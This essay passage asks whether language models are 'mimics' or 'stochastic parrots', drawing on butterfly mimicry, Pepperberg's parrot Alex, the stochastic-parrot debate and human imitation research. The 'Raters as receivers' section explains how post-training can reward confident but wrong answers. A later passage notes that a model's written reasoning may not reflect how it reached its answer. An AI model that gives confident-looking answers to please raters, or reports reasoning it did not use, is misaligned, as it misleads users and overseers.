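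The northern viceroy is a hard case for the definition. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that mimicry can be honest, as when both species are toxic, provided that the mimic has S2 mainly because of what S1 indicates in the original. The viceroy's ancestors presumably acquired their colours this way. But predators in northern Florida have few queens to learn from, and Prudic and colleagues saw no monarchs at any of their sites. In the north, the colours now seem to protect viceroys mainly because viceroys themselves taste bad. So the northern viceroy is a mimic by the origin of its colours, but what maintains them now makes it close to an ordinary honest signaller.

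### From a talking toy to an assistant

The toy that says "hello" meets the definition easily. Its designer chose the sound because English-speaking children hear it as a greeting. She may want the toy to greet its owner, but the toy itself has no intention. An airline's booking program that displays "Please enter the dates you wish to travel" is a mimic for the same reason.

Schwitzgebel (2026) says in *AI and Consciousness* that a calculator is not a mimic, because its designers built it to follow the rules of arithmetic regardless of what people do. If most people believed that 7 × 8 was 54, the calculator would still display 56, whereas a language model that had learned only from those people's writing would probably answer 54. The calculator displays its answers in human numerals so that people can read them, but this affects only how the answers look. Schwitzgebel puts AlphaGo, a program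 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, in the same category as the calculator.

He classes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mimic. Suppose it responds to a question about California's capital with "The capital of California is Sacramento." When a person writes this sentence (S1), it normally indicates that the writer knows the fact (F). GPT-3 produces the same sentence (S2) because people have written such sentences and because, on Schwitzgebel and Pober's account, its developers designed it for readers who would take its output as meaningful. They contrast this with a child who hears an adult call an unfamiliar object a "blicket" and repeats the word. The child is copying too, but she says "blicket" because she has understood that it is the object's name.

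A current assistant is a mixed case. If it multiplies two numbers with a calculator, the digits it reports depend on arithmetic, while the friendly sentence around them depends on human writing. Schwitzgebel thinks skepticism about what the output indicates is still warranted for now, because pretraining explains so much of that output.

### The stochastic chameleon

Writing in Nautilus in 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Millière reached a similar conclusion without mentioning a receiver. Critics had compared language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of their training text. He objected that the models also produce sentences nobody has written before and can use words that a user has just invented and defined. He suggested calling them "stochastic chameleons" because he was struck by how readily they adapted to their surroundings. Given the opening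 of a Jane Austen novel, a model would continue with a paragraph that sounded like Austen but appeared nowhere in her work. Given a few lines from an abusive internet forum, it would continue the abuse. If a user asked leading questions about a sentient AI, it would answer as one.

The comparison fits the models of that time better than it fits today's assistants. Developers now train assistants to keep a fairly constant manner, so if a user pastes in an abusive post, the assistant is more likely to comment on it than to continue it.

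Millière is right that animal mimicry needs neither intelligence nor agency. The pigment cells in a cuttlefish's skin do not have to intend anything to match the seabed. But the cuttlefish is a more disputed example of mimicry than the viceroy. Some biologists do not count blending into a background as mimicry, because it keeps a predator from noticing the animal, whereas a predator notices a mimic and takes it for something else. A language model's output is meant to be noticed, so in that respect it is more like a viceroy than a cuttlefish.

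His account is also incomplete, because the matching problem he describes explains how a cuttlefish or a language model comes to match its context, but not why cuttlefish have skin that can do this. That explanation involves predators' reactions. For a language model, the corresponding question is whose reactions explain its resemblance to human writers.

### Who is the receiver?

Pretraining has no equivalent of the receiver, such as a bird that responds to a mimic's signal, and the loss doesn't treat text as a sign of anything. The receiver matters in biology because a mimic has to match what the receiver perceives. According to *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, the receiver's perception of the mimic and the original shapes the mimic's signal, rather than similarity to the original. The pretraining loss instead scores similarity to human text directly, whether or not a reader would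 notice it.

*Mimicry in motion and morphology* notes that a mimic's resemblance need only be good enough to fool its receiver. Once birds can't tell the difference, a closer resemblance doesn't help the butterfly. Pretraining has no such stopping point. Suppose again that 60 percent of writers continue a phrase with one word and 40 percent with another. A model that assigns the two words probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an average loss of 0.678, while one that assigns them 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673. Training favours the second model, although a reader would have to tally several hundred uses of the two words to detect the difference. The loss also doesn't depend on how much a word matters to readers. Two words to which the model gave the same probability incur the same penalty, even if one is a "not" in a medical instruction and the other a "quite" in a diary.

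Schwitzgebel and Pober can answer that the receiver stands outside the training procedure. Developers train a model to match human text so that people can read and use its output. Similarly, the toy's loudspeaker doesn't interpret "hello", and the child enters the explanation only because the designer had children in mind. On this answer, humans are both the originals and the receivers. Biologists have a category for something similar, "signal mimicry". A University of Cambridge summary (2017) applies the term to the cuckoo finch, whose eggs look like those of the bird in whose nest it lays, because the host parent is the receiver for both its own eggs and the finch's. In the same way, people write for human readers, who also read a language model's output.

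I think this answer works for most chatbots, but it makes whether a network is a mimic depend on what its developers wanted. Suppose a company trains a network on the same text with the same loss and uses it only inside a dictation program, where it ranks possible transcriptions of what a speaker said. Nobody reads a sentence the network wrote or reacts to its resemblance to a human author. By the definition, this network isn't a mimic, even if it has the same weights as a chatbot that is one.

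Biology has similar cases. If a butterfly on an island without predators happened to look like a monarch, it would not be mimicking the monarch, however exact the likeness. So the dictation network does not refute the definition. But it does mean that whether GPT-3 is a mimic depends partly on why OpenAI built it and how people use it, which no one could learn by examining the network alone.

The definition also requires that developers aim for a resemblance that receivers react to because of what the feature indicates in people. A lonely user who enjoys a chatbot's warmth reacts this way, since warm words normally indicate a warm person. A programmer who asks for a sorting routine mostly cares whether it runs. If the code looks human only because the training text contained human code, the resemblance is a by-product, and the case is closer to the woman on the stepping stones than to the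 mime.

Users might be receivers in a more literal sense. Companies keep developing the models people like and abandon the ones they don't, which loosely resembles how predators determine which butterflies survive. But users choose among a handful of finished products for many reasons, including price, and their choices cannot explain the millions of small regularities a model picks up in pretraining.

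One could also leave the receiver out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces a language model's humanlike behaviour to "the training objective itself", and contrasts the model with an animal in pain, since nobody thinks the animal learned its behaviour by imitating other creatures in pain. This explanation applies equally to the dictation network and the chatbot. It shows that both copy people in the broadest sense, but not that either is a mimic in the sense that the viceroy is.

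### Raters as receivers

Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast rewards for correct answers, which weaken mimicry, with rewards for humanlike ones. They do not discuss whether the people who rate the answers are themselves receivers. Their definition implies that many are, and if so, some training that appears to reward correctness strengthens mimicry.

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about whether two medicines are safe to combine. One answer is orderly and confident but wrong, and the other is hesitant but correct. The rater is not a pharmacist and has no time to check. In human writing, orderly confidence (S1) is a fairly good sign that the writer knows the subject (F), so the rater prefers the first answer. Training then makes orderly, confident answers (S2) more probable. Each part of the definition is present, and the receiver's reaction changes the weights much as a bird's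 reaction changes the butterfly population. Developers often train another model to predict the raters' choices and use its scores instead, but the raters' reactions still explain which answers score well. The definition therefore fits this kind of post-training better than it fits pretraining, where the receiver exists only in the developers' plans.

The argument is weaker when the rater can check the answer. A pharmacist would have caught the error, and her ratings would have favoured the knowledge over the appearance of it. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly point out that any mimic could deceive an all-knowing receiver only by acquiring F. Real raters are somewhere between the hurried amateur and the all-knowing receiver. They may never find out that they approved a wrong answer, so they also have less at stake than most receivers in nature, such as a predator that loses a meal when it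 falls for a bluff.

The argument does not apply when a program does the checking. If the reward depends on whether code passes its tests, nobody is treating the code as a sign of the author's skill. Some of what human raters like is not mimicry either. They may favour headings and bulleted lists that few people would use in conversation, so the output has no human original to resemble. Biologists distinguish mimicry from perceptual exploitation, in which a trait appeals to a receiver's existing tendencies without resembling anything in particular. An assistant's frequent use of bullet points may be closer to perceptual exploitation.

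The effect of post-training depends on who or what assigns the reward, and it can differ between two sentences of the same reply. Suppose an assistant writes, "I'm glad you asked! 17 × 24 is 408." Raters probably rewarded the first sentence because it resembles what a friendly person would say. It is little evidence about whether anything in the system corresponds to gladness. The second sentence also began as an imitation of human text, but if developers have since rewarded the system on thousands of sums with checked results, its answers may now be a reliable sign that it can multiply. Similarly, the colours of viceroy butterflies in northern Florida began as a copy of another butterfly's warning but now accurately warn predators about the viceroy itself.

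## Is a language model like a parrot?

To parrot something is to repeat it without understanding it. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell applied this idea to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as joining up sequences of words from its training text, using information about how likely they are to occur together, "but without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and it applies here because a program draws the model's words from probabilities.

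The description contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the output consists of pieces of observed text, stitched together "haphazardly". The second is that meaning plays no part in the process. A tourist who assembles a request from a phrasebook stitches pieces together but means what she says. A program that picks nouns and verbs at random means nothing by its output, even though it may produce a sentence nobody has ever written.

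Bender and colleagues base the claim about meaning on the argument that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings, and that a model's training text contains only the forms. People who talk to each other also have something to convey and keep track of what the other person knows. Readers similarly form a partial picture of authors they have never met. Bender and colleagues think readers do this with a model's output too, and so find coherence in it that the readers themselves have supplied.

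Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated the gap between form and meaning in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Today's assistants would have plenty of advice about bears, because their training text contains plenty. The two sides disagree about whether that advice shows an understanding of bears or only a much longer record of messages.

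Most of the 2021 paper is about matters other than the parrot comparison. Bender and colleagues object to the energy that large models use, citing one training procedure that emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also object that internet text overrepresents some groups and that models can leak personal information. These objections don't depend on the parrot comparison, since a model that understood every word would use just as much electricity. The comparison is more closely connected to their worry that people will mistake a model's output for the words of someone accountable for its truth.

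### How the phrase has held up

Bender still defends the claim about meaning. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that companies encourage readers to imagine a mind behind the text, for example by having a chatbot call itself "I" or showing the moving dots that normally mean someone is typing.

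In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Mitchell (2026) presents "stochastic parrot" as a name for a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so when language models produce fluent language, people conclude that the models are intelligent. That inference would be bad even if some model turned out to be intelligent, because fluency alone doesn't show intelligence.

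In *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the original definition sentence by sentence and accepts some parts more readily than others. Bender and colleagues wrote that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the internet is people doing exactly that, but answers that the text preserves the form of such exchanges and not the intent behind them. He also doubts that access to a railway timetable changes much, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. This dismissal seems too quick, since a station clerk may also learn from a screen that a train has left. The clerk differs in knowing what a train is, but he brings that knowledge to the text.

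Salvaggio has the most trouble with the claim that the output doesn't reflect any model of the reader's state of mind. Companies use human ratings to adjust a model's answers to an imagined reader, so some idea of readers has shaped the text, even if the model doesn't represent a reader while generating it. In *on flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, he prefers "stochastic flocks" to "stochastic parrots" for systems of several cooperating agents.

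Other critics dispute the argument about meaning. *polly wants a better argument* points out that the argument concerns systems trained only on linguistic form, and contends that it therefore applies to no major model since 2023. Developers now commonly train models on images as well as text, and reward them for results. A defender could reply that an image file is just another kind of form, but would then have to explain why light falling on a human retina is anything more.

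In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) accepts that a parrot trained to produce the sounds of "Nero played while Rome burned" has not used the sentence meaningfully. But he argues that a language model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts to express, because the words already belong to a shared language. People rely on that language too, as when someone who picked up the name "Nero" in conversation uses it to refer to the emperor while knowing almost nothing about him. Grindrod's view would make the model's sentences meaningful without showing that the model means anything by them, so it is compatible with much of what Bender says about intent.

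### How parrots learn sounds

Parrots are among the few animals that learn their calls by listening, which also bears on the comparison. Many animals are born with theirs. A monkey raised among monkeys of another species still makes its own species' calls, as a linguist explains in Persuasion's *Gašper Beguš on Why Language Doesn’t Make Humans Special*.

Biologists know the steps best from songbirds. A young bird hears an adult's song and memorizes it. Later, sometimes months later, it begins to produce rough, rambling sounds. It listens to itself and adjusts its sounds until they match the song it memorized. In an experiment published in 1965, Masakazu Konishi deafened white-crowned sparrows that had heard the adult song but had not yet practised it. They never sang normally, so the birds needed to hear their own attempts as well as remember the song.

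Parrots appear to learn in a broadly similar way, although their song circuits are arranged differently and many species keep learning as adults. Budgerigars, which are small parrots, also depend on hearing themselves. When researchers deafened adult birds, their calls deteriorated.

Copying helps parrots form and keep social ties. A male budgerigar that pairs with a female changes his contact call, the short call that keeps birds in touch, to resemble hers. Young green-rumped parrotlets in Venezuela learn individual contact calls from the adults that raise them. When Karl Berg and colleagues moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls came to resemble those of their foster parents. A pet parrot probably copies human speech because it lives with people instead of a flock. It has a reason to copy the people around it, since familiar sounds get their attention.

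In a survey published in 2022, the biologist Lauryn Benedict and colleagues collected owners' reports on nearly 900 companion parrots. Owners said that 89 percent of the birds used human words or sounds in fitting contexts, such as saying "goodnight" when the lights go out. The reports may overstate this, because owners are fond of their birds and likely to remember a well-timed "goodnight" better than a mistimed one. A parrot could also learn that the word goes with darkness without knowing that it is a farewell. Still, the reports don't fit the idea that parrots repeat sounds at random.

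### Alex

*In defense of stochastic parrots* takes it as obvious that parrots do not understand words the way people do. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg tested how well one parrot could learn to understand them. She bought Alex, a grey parrot, from a pet shop in 1977 and worked with him until he died in 2007.

Pepperberg trained Alex by letting him watch two people. One held up an object, such as a cork, and asked the other what it was. If the second person said "cork", she got the cork to play with. If she gave a wrong answer, the first person scolded her and took the object out of sight. The two then swapped roles to show Alex that either person could ask or answer, and he could join in himself. When he named the cork correctly, he got the cork rather than a nut, which tied the word to the object. When Pepperberg later tried to teach young grey parrots from audiotapes and videos, without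 a person to interact with them, they did not learn to use the words as labels.

Alex learned labels for about fifty objects and for several colours, shapes and materials. In tests published in 1987, an examiner showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer with the name of a category: colour, shape, or "mah-mah", his word for matter. Naming something he saw, such as "green", would have been wrong. Guessing among the three categories would have been right roughly a third of the time. He was right on about 70 to 77 percent of trials with familiar objects, and on 82 to 85 percent when the objects combined colours, shapes and materials in ways new to him. Pepperberg suspected that he tried harder for new objects because he got to keep them for a while.

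In a number test published in 1994, the parrot Alex saw trays of mixed objects, such as one with one orange piece of chalk, two orange pieces of wood, four purple pieces of wood and five purple pieces of chalk. When asked how many purple pieces of wood there were, he had to answer "four", the number of objects that matched both the color and the material. He got 83.3 percent of such questions right.

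Skeptics suspected that people were giving the parrot the answers without realising it. They were thinking of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who relaxed very slightly when he reached the right number. Hans could not answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer.

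Pepperberg took precautions against cueing. The examiner had not trained Alex on the task being tested. Pepperberg, who knew his pronunciation best, sat with her back to the tray and repeated what she had heard him say, so that knowing the right answer could not affect how she interpreted an unclear sound. The tests mixed questions on different topics. Cueing Alex would also have been harder than cueing Hans, because Alex needed a different cue for each word, while Hans only needed to know when to stop. But the examiner could see the objects, so the tests do not rule out every possible hint.

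Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, did not think Alex was using language at all. He thought Alex was performing a complicated discrimination in which something in front of the bird always prompted the response. This is a fair reason to doubt that Alex used language, but a much weaker reason to doubt that his words were connected to anything. To answer "four" about the purple wood, Alex had to connect words with features of what he saw. Yet nearly all of these results come from one unusually well-trained bird, so we cannot infer much from them about what an ordinary pet means by "hello".

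### Does a parrot know what it is copying?

A parrot can be aware of the sound it copies without understanding it. When a parrot reproduces the ring of a telephone, there is nothing to understand, but it may have the sound in mind as something to match. Alex, by contrast, had copied the sound "four" from people, but when he said it about the pieces of wood, he was presumably trying to answer a question and not to sound like anyone.

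The best evidence that vocal learners remember the sound they are copying comes from the way they practise. A bird that stores a sound, tries to produce it, hears the result and corrects its attempt is using the memory as a target. Pepperberg and colleagues recorded the parrot Alex when he was alone and found him practising words that he was still learning. On another occasion, when he was learning "spool", he already knew "wool", and at first he said something like "s", a pause, and then "wool". Months later he produced "spool" in a form close to that of his trainers. This is hard to explain unless he had some record of how the word ought to sound, though it doesn't require inner speech.

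In 1992, the psychologist Bruce Moore reported on a grey parrot that lived alone except for his visits. Several times a day, he performed a few fixed gestures for it, each with its own phrase, such as waving while saying "ciao". Cameras later recorded the bird saying "ciao" and waving a foot when it was alone in the room and had no reward to gain. Because the bird said "ciao", we can tell which of Moore's gestures it was copying.

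None of this shows that a parrot knows it is copying, as a forger does. Some copying by parrots may even be involuntary. Researchers trained blue-throated macaws to raise a leg or spread their wings at a hand signal, and the birds did worse when they could see another macaw performing the wrong action, apparently because they tended to copy it. Most people who keep parrots are sure that the birds have conscious experience, and many scientists agree, but vocal copying by itself is weak evidence for it.

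### Parrot and model compared

| | Parrot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the original | Hears the speaker, and often lives with them | Receives text during pretraining, and sometimes a text to copy in the user's request |
| Memory of particular sounds or texts | Stores particular sounds, sometimes in a recognisable voice | Can reproduce some passages word for word, but not most of what it was trained on |
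| Correction of attempts | Hears its own attempt and compares it with a remembered sound | Makes no attempts in pretraining; a separate program computes the corrections |
| New combinations | Few, such as Alex's "s-wool" | Constant, across almost any subject |
| Use in context | Often fitting, according to owners; careful tests exist for only a few birds | Fitting across a very wide range of requests |
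| Social purpose | Keeps contact with a flock or a family | Serves the purposes of developers and users |

On most of these points, a parrot comes much closer than a pretrained model to satisfying the awareness condition. It meets the people it copies, and it copies them partly because they matter to it. Most importantly, the parrot itself compares its attempt with the original, whereas in pretraining that comparison happens outside the network. If a mimic must be aware of what it copies, calling a language model a parrot makes the model seem more like a mimic than it is.

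The difference narrows when a system is in use, such as when the assistant is given the grandfather's letters. If the assistant writes a draft, compares it with the letters and revises it, the process is something like the bird's cycle of attempt and correction, except that the original is in the assistant's input instead of its memory. It would take testing to find out whether the assistant really uses the comparison or only writes sentences that describe one.

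A language model can write a paragraph, or correctly use a word from a definition it has just been given, and no parrot can do either. The word "parrot" therefore understates the model's skill, but it also suggests more contact with the people it copies than the model has. The parrot Alex fits the metaphor poorly for another reason, which is that he learned his words while seeing and handling the things they named, such as corks and coloured wood. Bender and colleagues say that a model's training text lacks this kind of connection between words and things.

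### Does the metaphor suit reasoning models?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie think that the parrot metaphor fit early language models but no longer does. They are referring to reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. To multiply 23 by 47, such a model might first write that 23 × 40 is 920, then that 23 × 7 is 161. Both results are now part of the text it uses to predict what comes next, so it only has to add them to reach 1,081. It can also detect a wrong step and go back.

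Post-training for such a model often begins with step-by-step solutions that people have written, so the model starts by imitating the look of human reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows, often with checked answers. Kempt and Lavie argue that a system which produces new information in this way is reasoning, even if it learned to do so by imitating people who think out loud. They think reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour, and they note that people also use methods they don't fully understand. Many of us, for example, learned long division without fully understanding why it works.

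Kempt and Lavie give two reasons for dropping the parrot metaphor. First, it groups language models with parrots as things that are not humanlike, which suggests that a model's speech must be worse than a person's because it is different. Second, it may lead people who know little about the technology to underestimate it, which would leave them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to support regulation. This second worry is plausible, but Kempt and Lavie offer no survey showing this effect. It also concerns whether the metaphor is wise to use, not whether it is accurate.

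Their central contrast is that reasoning models, "unlike parrots", gain information from their own utterances. This is wrong about parrots, since a parrot that practises a word learns from hearing itself how far the sound still is from the one it remembers. There is still a difference, because a reasoning model uses its own words to get closer to the solution of a problem, and that solution need not resemble anything in its training text.

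Kempt and Lavie concede that reasoning models lack common sense and any grounding in the world, that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that the models still work with probabilities. They also mention experiments in which a model did as well with meaningless filler as with written steps, but failed when it had neither. The filler evidently let the model do computation that the text did not describe, so it is risky to read the written steps as a record of how a model reached its answer.

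The best argument for keeping the metaphor is that it was never about how well a model performs. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, and they list "reasoning" and "chain of thought" among the terms that mislead people. On this view, a model that multiplies correctly still has nothing it wants to tell anyone, and no one is committed to what it writes as a person is committed to a promise. *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, from the radio station WHYY, reports that Bender similarly describes the metaphor as a way to make vivid that the systems do not understand.

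This reply defends the claim about meaning and intent, but not the claim that output is haphazardly stitched from observed text. Training that rewards answers checked for correctness favors steps that lead to right answers, whether or not people have written those steps, so "haphazardly" is a poor description of the result. Also, if no performance could count against the metaphor, we cannot use it to predict what a model will fail to do, yet people who call a model a stochastic parrot often make such predictions. A defender who wants to keep the claim about meaning open to evidence would have to examine whether the model's internal states represent anything beyond words.

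## How much do people know of what they copy?

An impressionist knows whom she is copying, which of his habits she is copying, and that she is doing it. People also pick up accents, grammar, gestures and tunes while knowing much less, which weakens the case for making awareness part of what "mimic" means and then asking whether a machine has it. Psychologists have studied this less aware copying for decades but don't agree on what to call it.

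### "Imitation" and "mimicry" in psychology

Suppose a woman opens a stuck jar by tapping the edge of its lid on the table, and a boy watches her.

The broadest definition of imitation comes from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) describes an action as imitation if observing another person's movements makes the copier's body move in the same pattern, part for part. If the boy taps a jar because he saw the woman do it, he is imitating her, even if he doesn't mean to or doesn't know why she tapped. Farmer and colleagues chose this definition because it makes no assumptions about intentions. It does assume a body, so it would exclude a language model whether or not the model was aware of what it copied.

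Many comparative psychologists, who study animals alongside children, follow Michael Tomasello, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter in distinguishing imitation from mimicry and emulation. Suppose a boy watches a woman tap the lid of a jar to open it. As Froese and Leavens (2014) describe this tradition in *The direct perception hypothesis*, he imitates her only if he taps the lid and also understands that she was trying to open the jar. If he taps without understanding this, he is only mimicking her. If he opens the jar by running hot water over the lid, he is emulating her. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, notes that psychologists use "emulation" for copying the end result, the object's movement or the demonstrator's intention without copying the method.

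Social psychologists use "mimicry" for copying that people do without noticing. If a woman drums her fingers while she talks and a boy begins to drum his without realising that he is copying her, he is mimicking her in this sense.

Both technical uses of "mimicry" conflict with the awareness condition. In comparative psychology, a copier who understands what the original is doing is called an imitator rather than a mimic. In social psychology, a boy who drums his fingers on purpose to tease the woman is no longer an example of the effect. The conflict is sharper in social psychology. An animal that copies a gesture without seeing its point may still be watching the gesture closely, so it could have a target, but a boy who copies the woman's drumming without meaning to may not have noticed it at all.

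Like engineers' usage, these definitions can't settle what the ordinary word means, and psychologists don't apply them consistently either. Froese and Leavens note that psychologists speak of "imitation" in newborns, who presumably don't understand anyone's goals. But the definitions show that many researchers who study copying needed a word for copying unknowingly and chose "mimicry".

### The chameleon effect

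Chartrand and Bargh (1999), in *The Chameleon Effect*, asked students at New York University to take turns with a partner describing magazine photographs. Each participant worked with two partners, one after the other, and both were really the experimenters' assistants. One partner rubbed his or her face throughout the session and the other shook a foot. Only one of them smiled. The camera filmed only the participant, so the judges who later counted the face rubs and foot shakes could not see what the partner was doing.

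The 35 participants in the final sample smiled about once a minute with the smiling partner and about once every three minutes with the other. They also rubbed their faces more often with the face-rubbing partner and shook their feet more often with the foot-shaking one. The combined result for the two mannerisms was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but the p-value for foot shaking alone (0.06) was just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

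Afterwards the experimenter asked whether anything about the partners had stood out. One participant mentioned hand movements and two mentioned a slouch, but nobody mentioned the face rubbing or the foot shaking. Most said they hadn't noticed them. But a participant who briefly noticed a shaking foot and forgot it before the questions would have given the same answer. If the participants did copy the foot shaking, their eyes and brains must have registered it, but they apparently weren't aware that they had seen it and were copying it.

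Later studies have not found the effect consistently. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, in which Förster and colleagues (2022) found mimicry of smiling but not of foot shaking or face rubbing. This result is worse than the atlas's label, "mixed", suggests. Smiling is the weakest evidence of unnoticed copying among the three behaviours, since people often smile back at someone because she seems friendly. In *How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions* (2023), people copied yawning and scratching more than lip-biting, but not more than face-touching.

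Genschow, van Den Bossche and colleagues (2017), in *Mimicry and automatic imitation are not correlated*, found more support for the basic effect in a larger experiment. They filmed 196 students watching two ten-minute videos of a woman reading a children's story. Every 20 seconds she touched her nose in one video and her hair in the other, and on average the students' own touching shifted to match.

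The same students also did a task used to study copying. They had to lift an index finger when they saw the number 1 and a middle finger when they saw the number 2, while a hand on the screen lifted the same finger, the other finger or neither. They responded in 426 milliseconds on average when the hand lifted the same finger and in 473 when it lifted the other. Psychologists call this effect automatic imitation. Genschow and colleagues say that in their experience, participants are well aware that the hand affects them, although nobody had tested this. If so, a person can be aware of a movement, try to ignore it, and still be drawn towards copying it without intending to.

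Students who showed a lot of one kind of copying did not tend to show a lot of the other. The correlations between the two tasks ranged from −0.12 to 0.02. One might conclude that noticed and unnoticed copying have different causes, but the measure of mimicry was too unreliable for that. A student who copied the woman often in the even-numbered minutes was no more likely than anyone else to copy her in the odd-numbered ones. Unreliable measures hide correlations, in a way that a standard formula describes:

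observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The main reaction-time score had a reliability of 0.86, but Genschow and colleagues calculated a reliability slightly below zero for the mimicry score. Even if the mimicry score's reliability had been 0.1, a perfect true correlation between the two scores would have appeared as only about 0.29. Their experiment is good evidence that people copy strangers' gestures on average, but we can't use it to identify strong mimics or to determine whether the two tasks involve the same process.

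### Does unnoticed copying have an audience?

By Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, a copier is a mimic only if the resemblance exists because of how a receiver reacts to it. Unnoticed copying could meet this requirement if people acquired the habit because it pleases others. In a second experiment, Chartrand and Bargh's assistants copied the posture and movements of 37 participants and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with 35 others. The copied participants rated the assistants' likeability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 in the other group. Chartrand and Bargh concluded that copying is a kind of "social glue".

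Later researchers have been more cautious. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (2016) describes the effects of being copied as "fragile" and recommends larger samples. Wicher, Krumhuber and Murata (2025) say that attempts to replicate the benefits have often produced inconsistent results. In their own study, copying someone's choices created a stronger bond than copying their movements. If copying does win people over, that could explain why people do it even if no one is aware of it, just as predators' reactions explain a viceroy's wing pattern.

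### How to copy something without noticing it

Chartrand and Bargh's explanation is that seeing an action and performing it involve overlapping representations, so seeing it makes a person slightly more likely to do it. This raises the question of how the sight of an action becomes linked to the right movement, since watching someone else's hand move has little in common with sending a command to one's own muscles.

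Farmer and colleagues think ordinary learning accounts for most of these links. When a baby closes her hand, she often sees it close. At four months, infants spend about 40 percent of their waking time looking at their own hands. The baby comes to associate the sight with the movement, and later the sight of another person's hand closing can prompt the same movement. Babies can't see their own faces, but parents copy their babies' expressions about once a minute, which lets the baby associate the feeling of smiling with the sight of a smile.

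Training can also change such links. Caroline Catmur and colleagues had adults repeatedly move an index finger while watching someone move a little finger, and vice versa. Afterwards, the adults' motor systems responded more strongly to seeing the mismatched finger move than the matching one. If imitation depended only on an inborn matching mechanism, a training session shouldn't be able to reverse the usual stronger response to the matching finger.

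On this account, a person can imitate without having a target in mind, as long as certain sights have gone together with certain movements in their past experience. This kind of imitation is closer to behavioural cloning, which learns from recorded pairs of situations and actions, than to a painter copying a picture.

Subiaul doubts that general learning is the whole explanation, and thinks people have also evolved specialised mechanisms for copying. He bases this on apes raised or trained by humans, which copy familiar actions much better than other apes do but remain poor at copying new gestures and new uses of tools. In one comparison, toddlers of 30 months were almost twice as accurate as these apes even with familiar actions, such as spinning an object. This is a reasonable argument against explaining everything by experience, though an ape in a human household still doesn't have a human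 child's experience.

### Useless steps and better routes

Children sometimes copy more than they need to. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees, and children aged three and four, how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top of the box, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly left out the first step when the box was transparent and they could see that the step was useless. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

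Children often copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. Froese and Leavens mention a three-year-old who saw an adult twist a useless pin 16 times and then twisted it 161 times. Children can identify the useless steps, sometimes calling them "silly", and still copy them even when an adult has told them not to. Five-year-olds do this more consistently than three-year-olds. Children also say that they had to do it the way the adult did, and protest when someone else skips a useless step. They seem to treat copying the steps as a rule, like taking off one's shoes at the door.

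Froese and Leavens propose that people copy an action's details most faithfully when they can't see its point. An observer who sees that a man is trying to reach a shelf notices his aim and overlooks exactly how he moves his arms, but if he makes strange gestures, she notices the movements themselves. Many human customs and words have no visible purpose, so a child has more reason than a chimpanzee to copy exactly. If this is right, a close copy may be a sign that the copier doesn't understand what she is copying, at least at first. The proposal fits the experiments well, but Froese and Leavens offered it to explain results that other researchers had already collected, and other explanations of overimitation remain possible.

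In other situations, children copy less than they see. An 18-month-old who watches an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart will often pull it apart herself, producing a result she never saw. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model to predict people's slips along with everything else.

Bumblebees can also improve on what they watch. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bees to roll a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. Some of these bees had learned to fetch the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had glued down the two nearer ones. Other bees watched them and then had a turn with all three balls free to move. These observers usually took the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour from the one in the demonstration.

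The observer bees were emulating the demonstrator, since they achieved the same result by a shorter route, but they may not have understood what it was trying to do. A bee might have learned only that a ball in the centre brings sugar, and then used the first ball it came to. Either way, the bees did better than the demonstrator they copied, even with tiny brains, and some trained systems also outperform their demonstrators.

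### Learning a skill from someone who can't explain it

A person who learns a skill usually knows who she is learning from, but it can be much harder for her or her teacher to say what she has learned.

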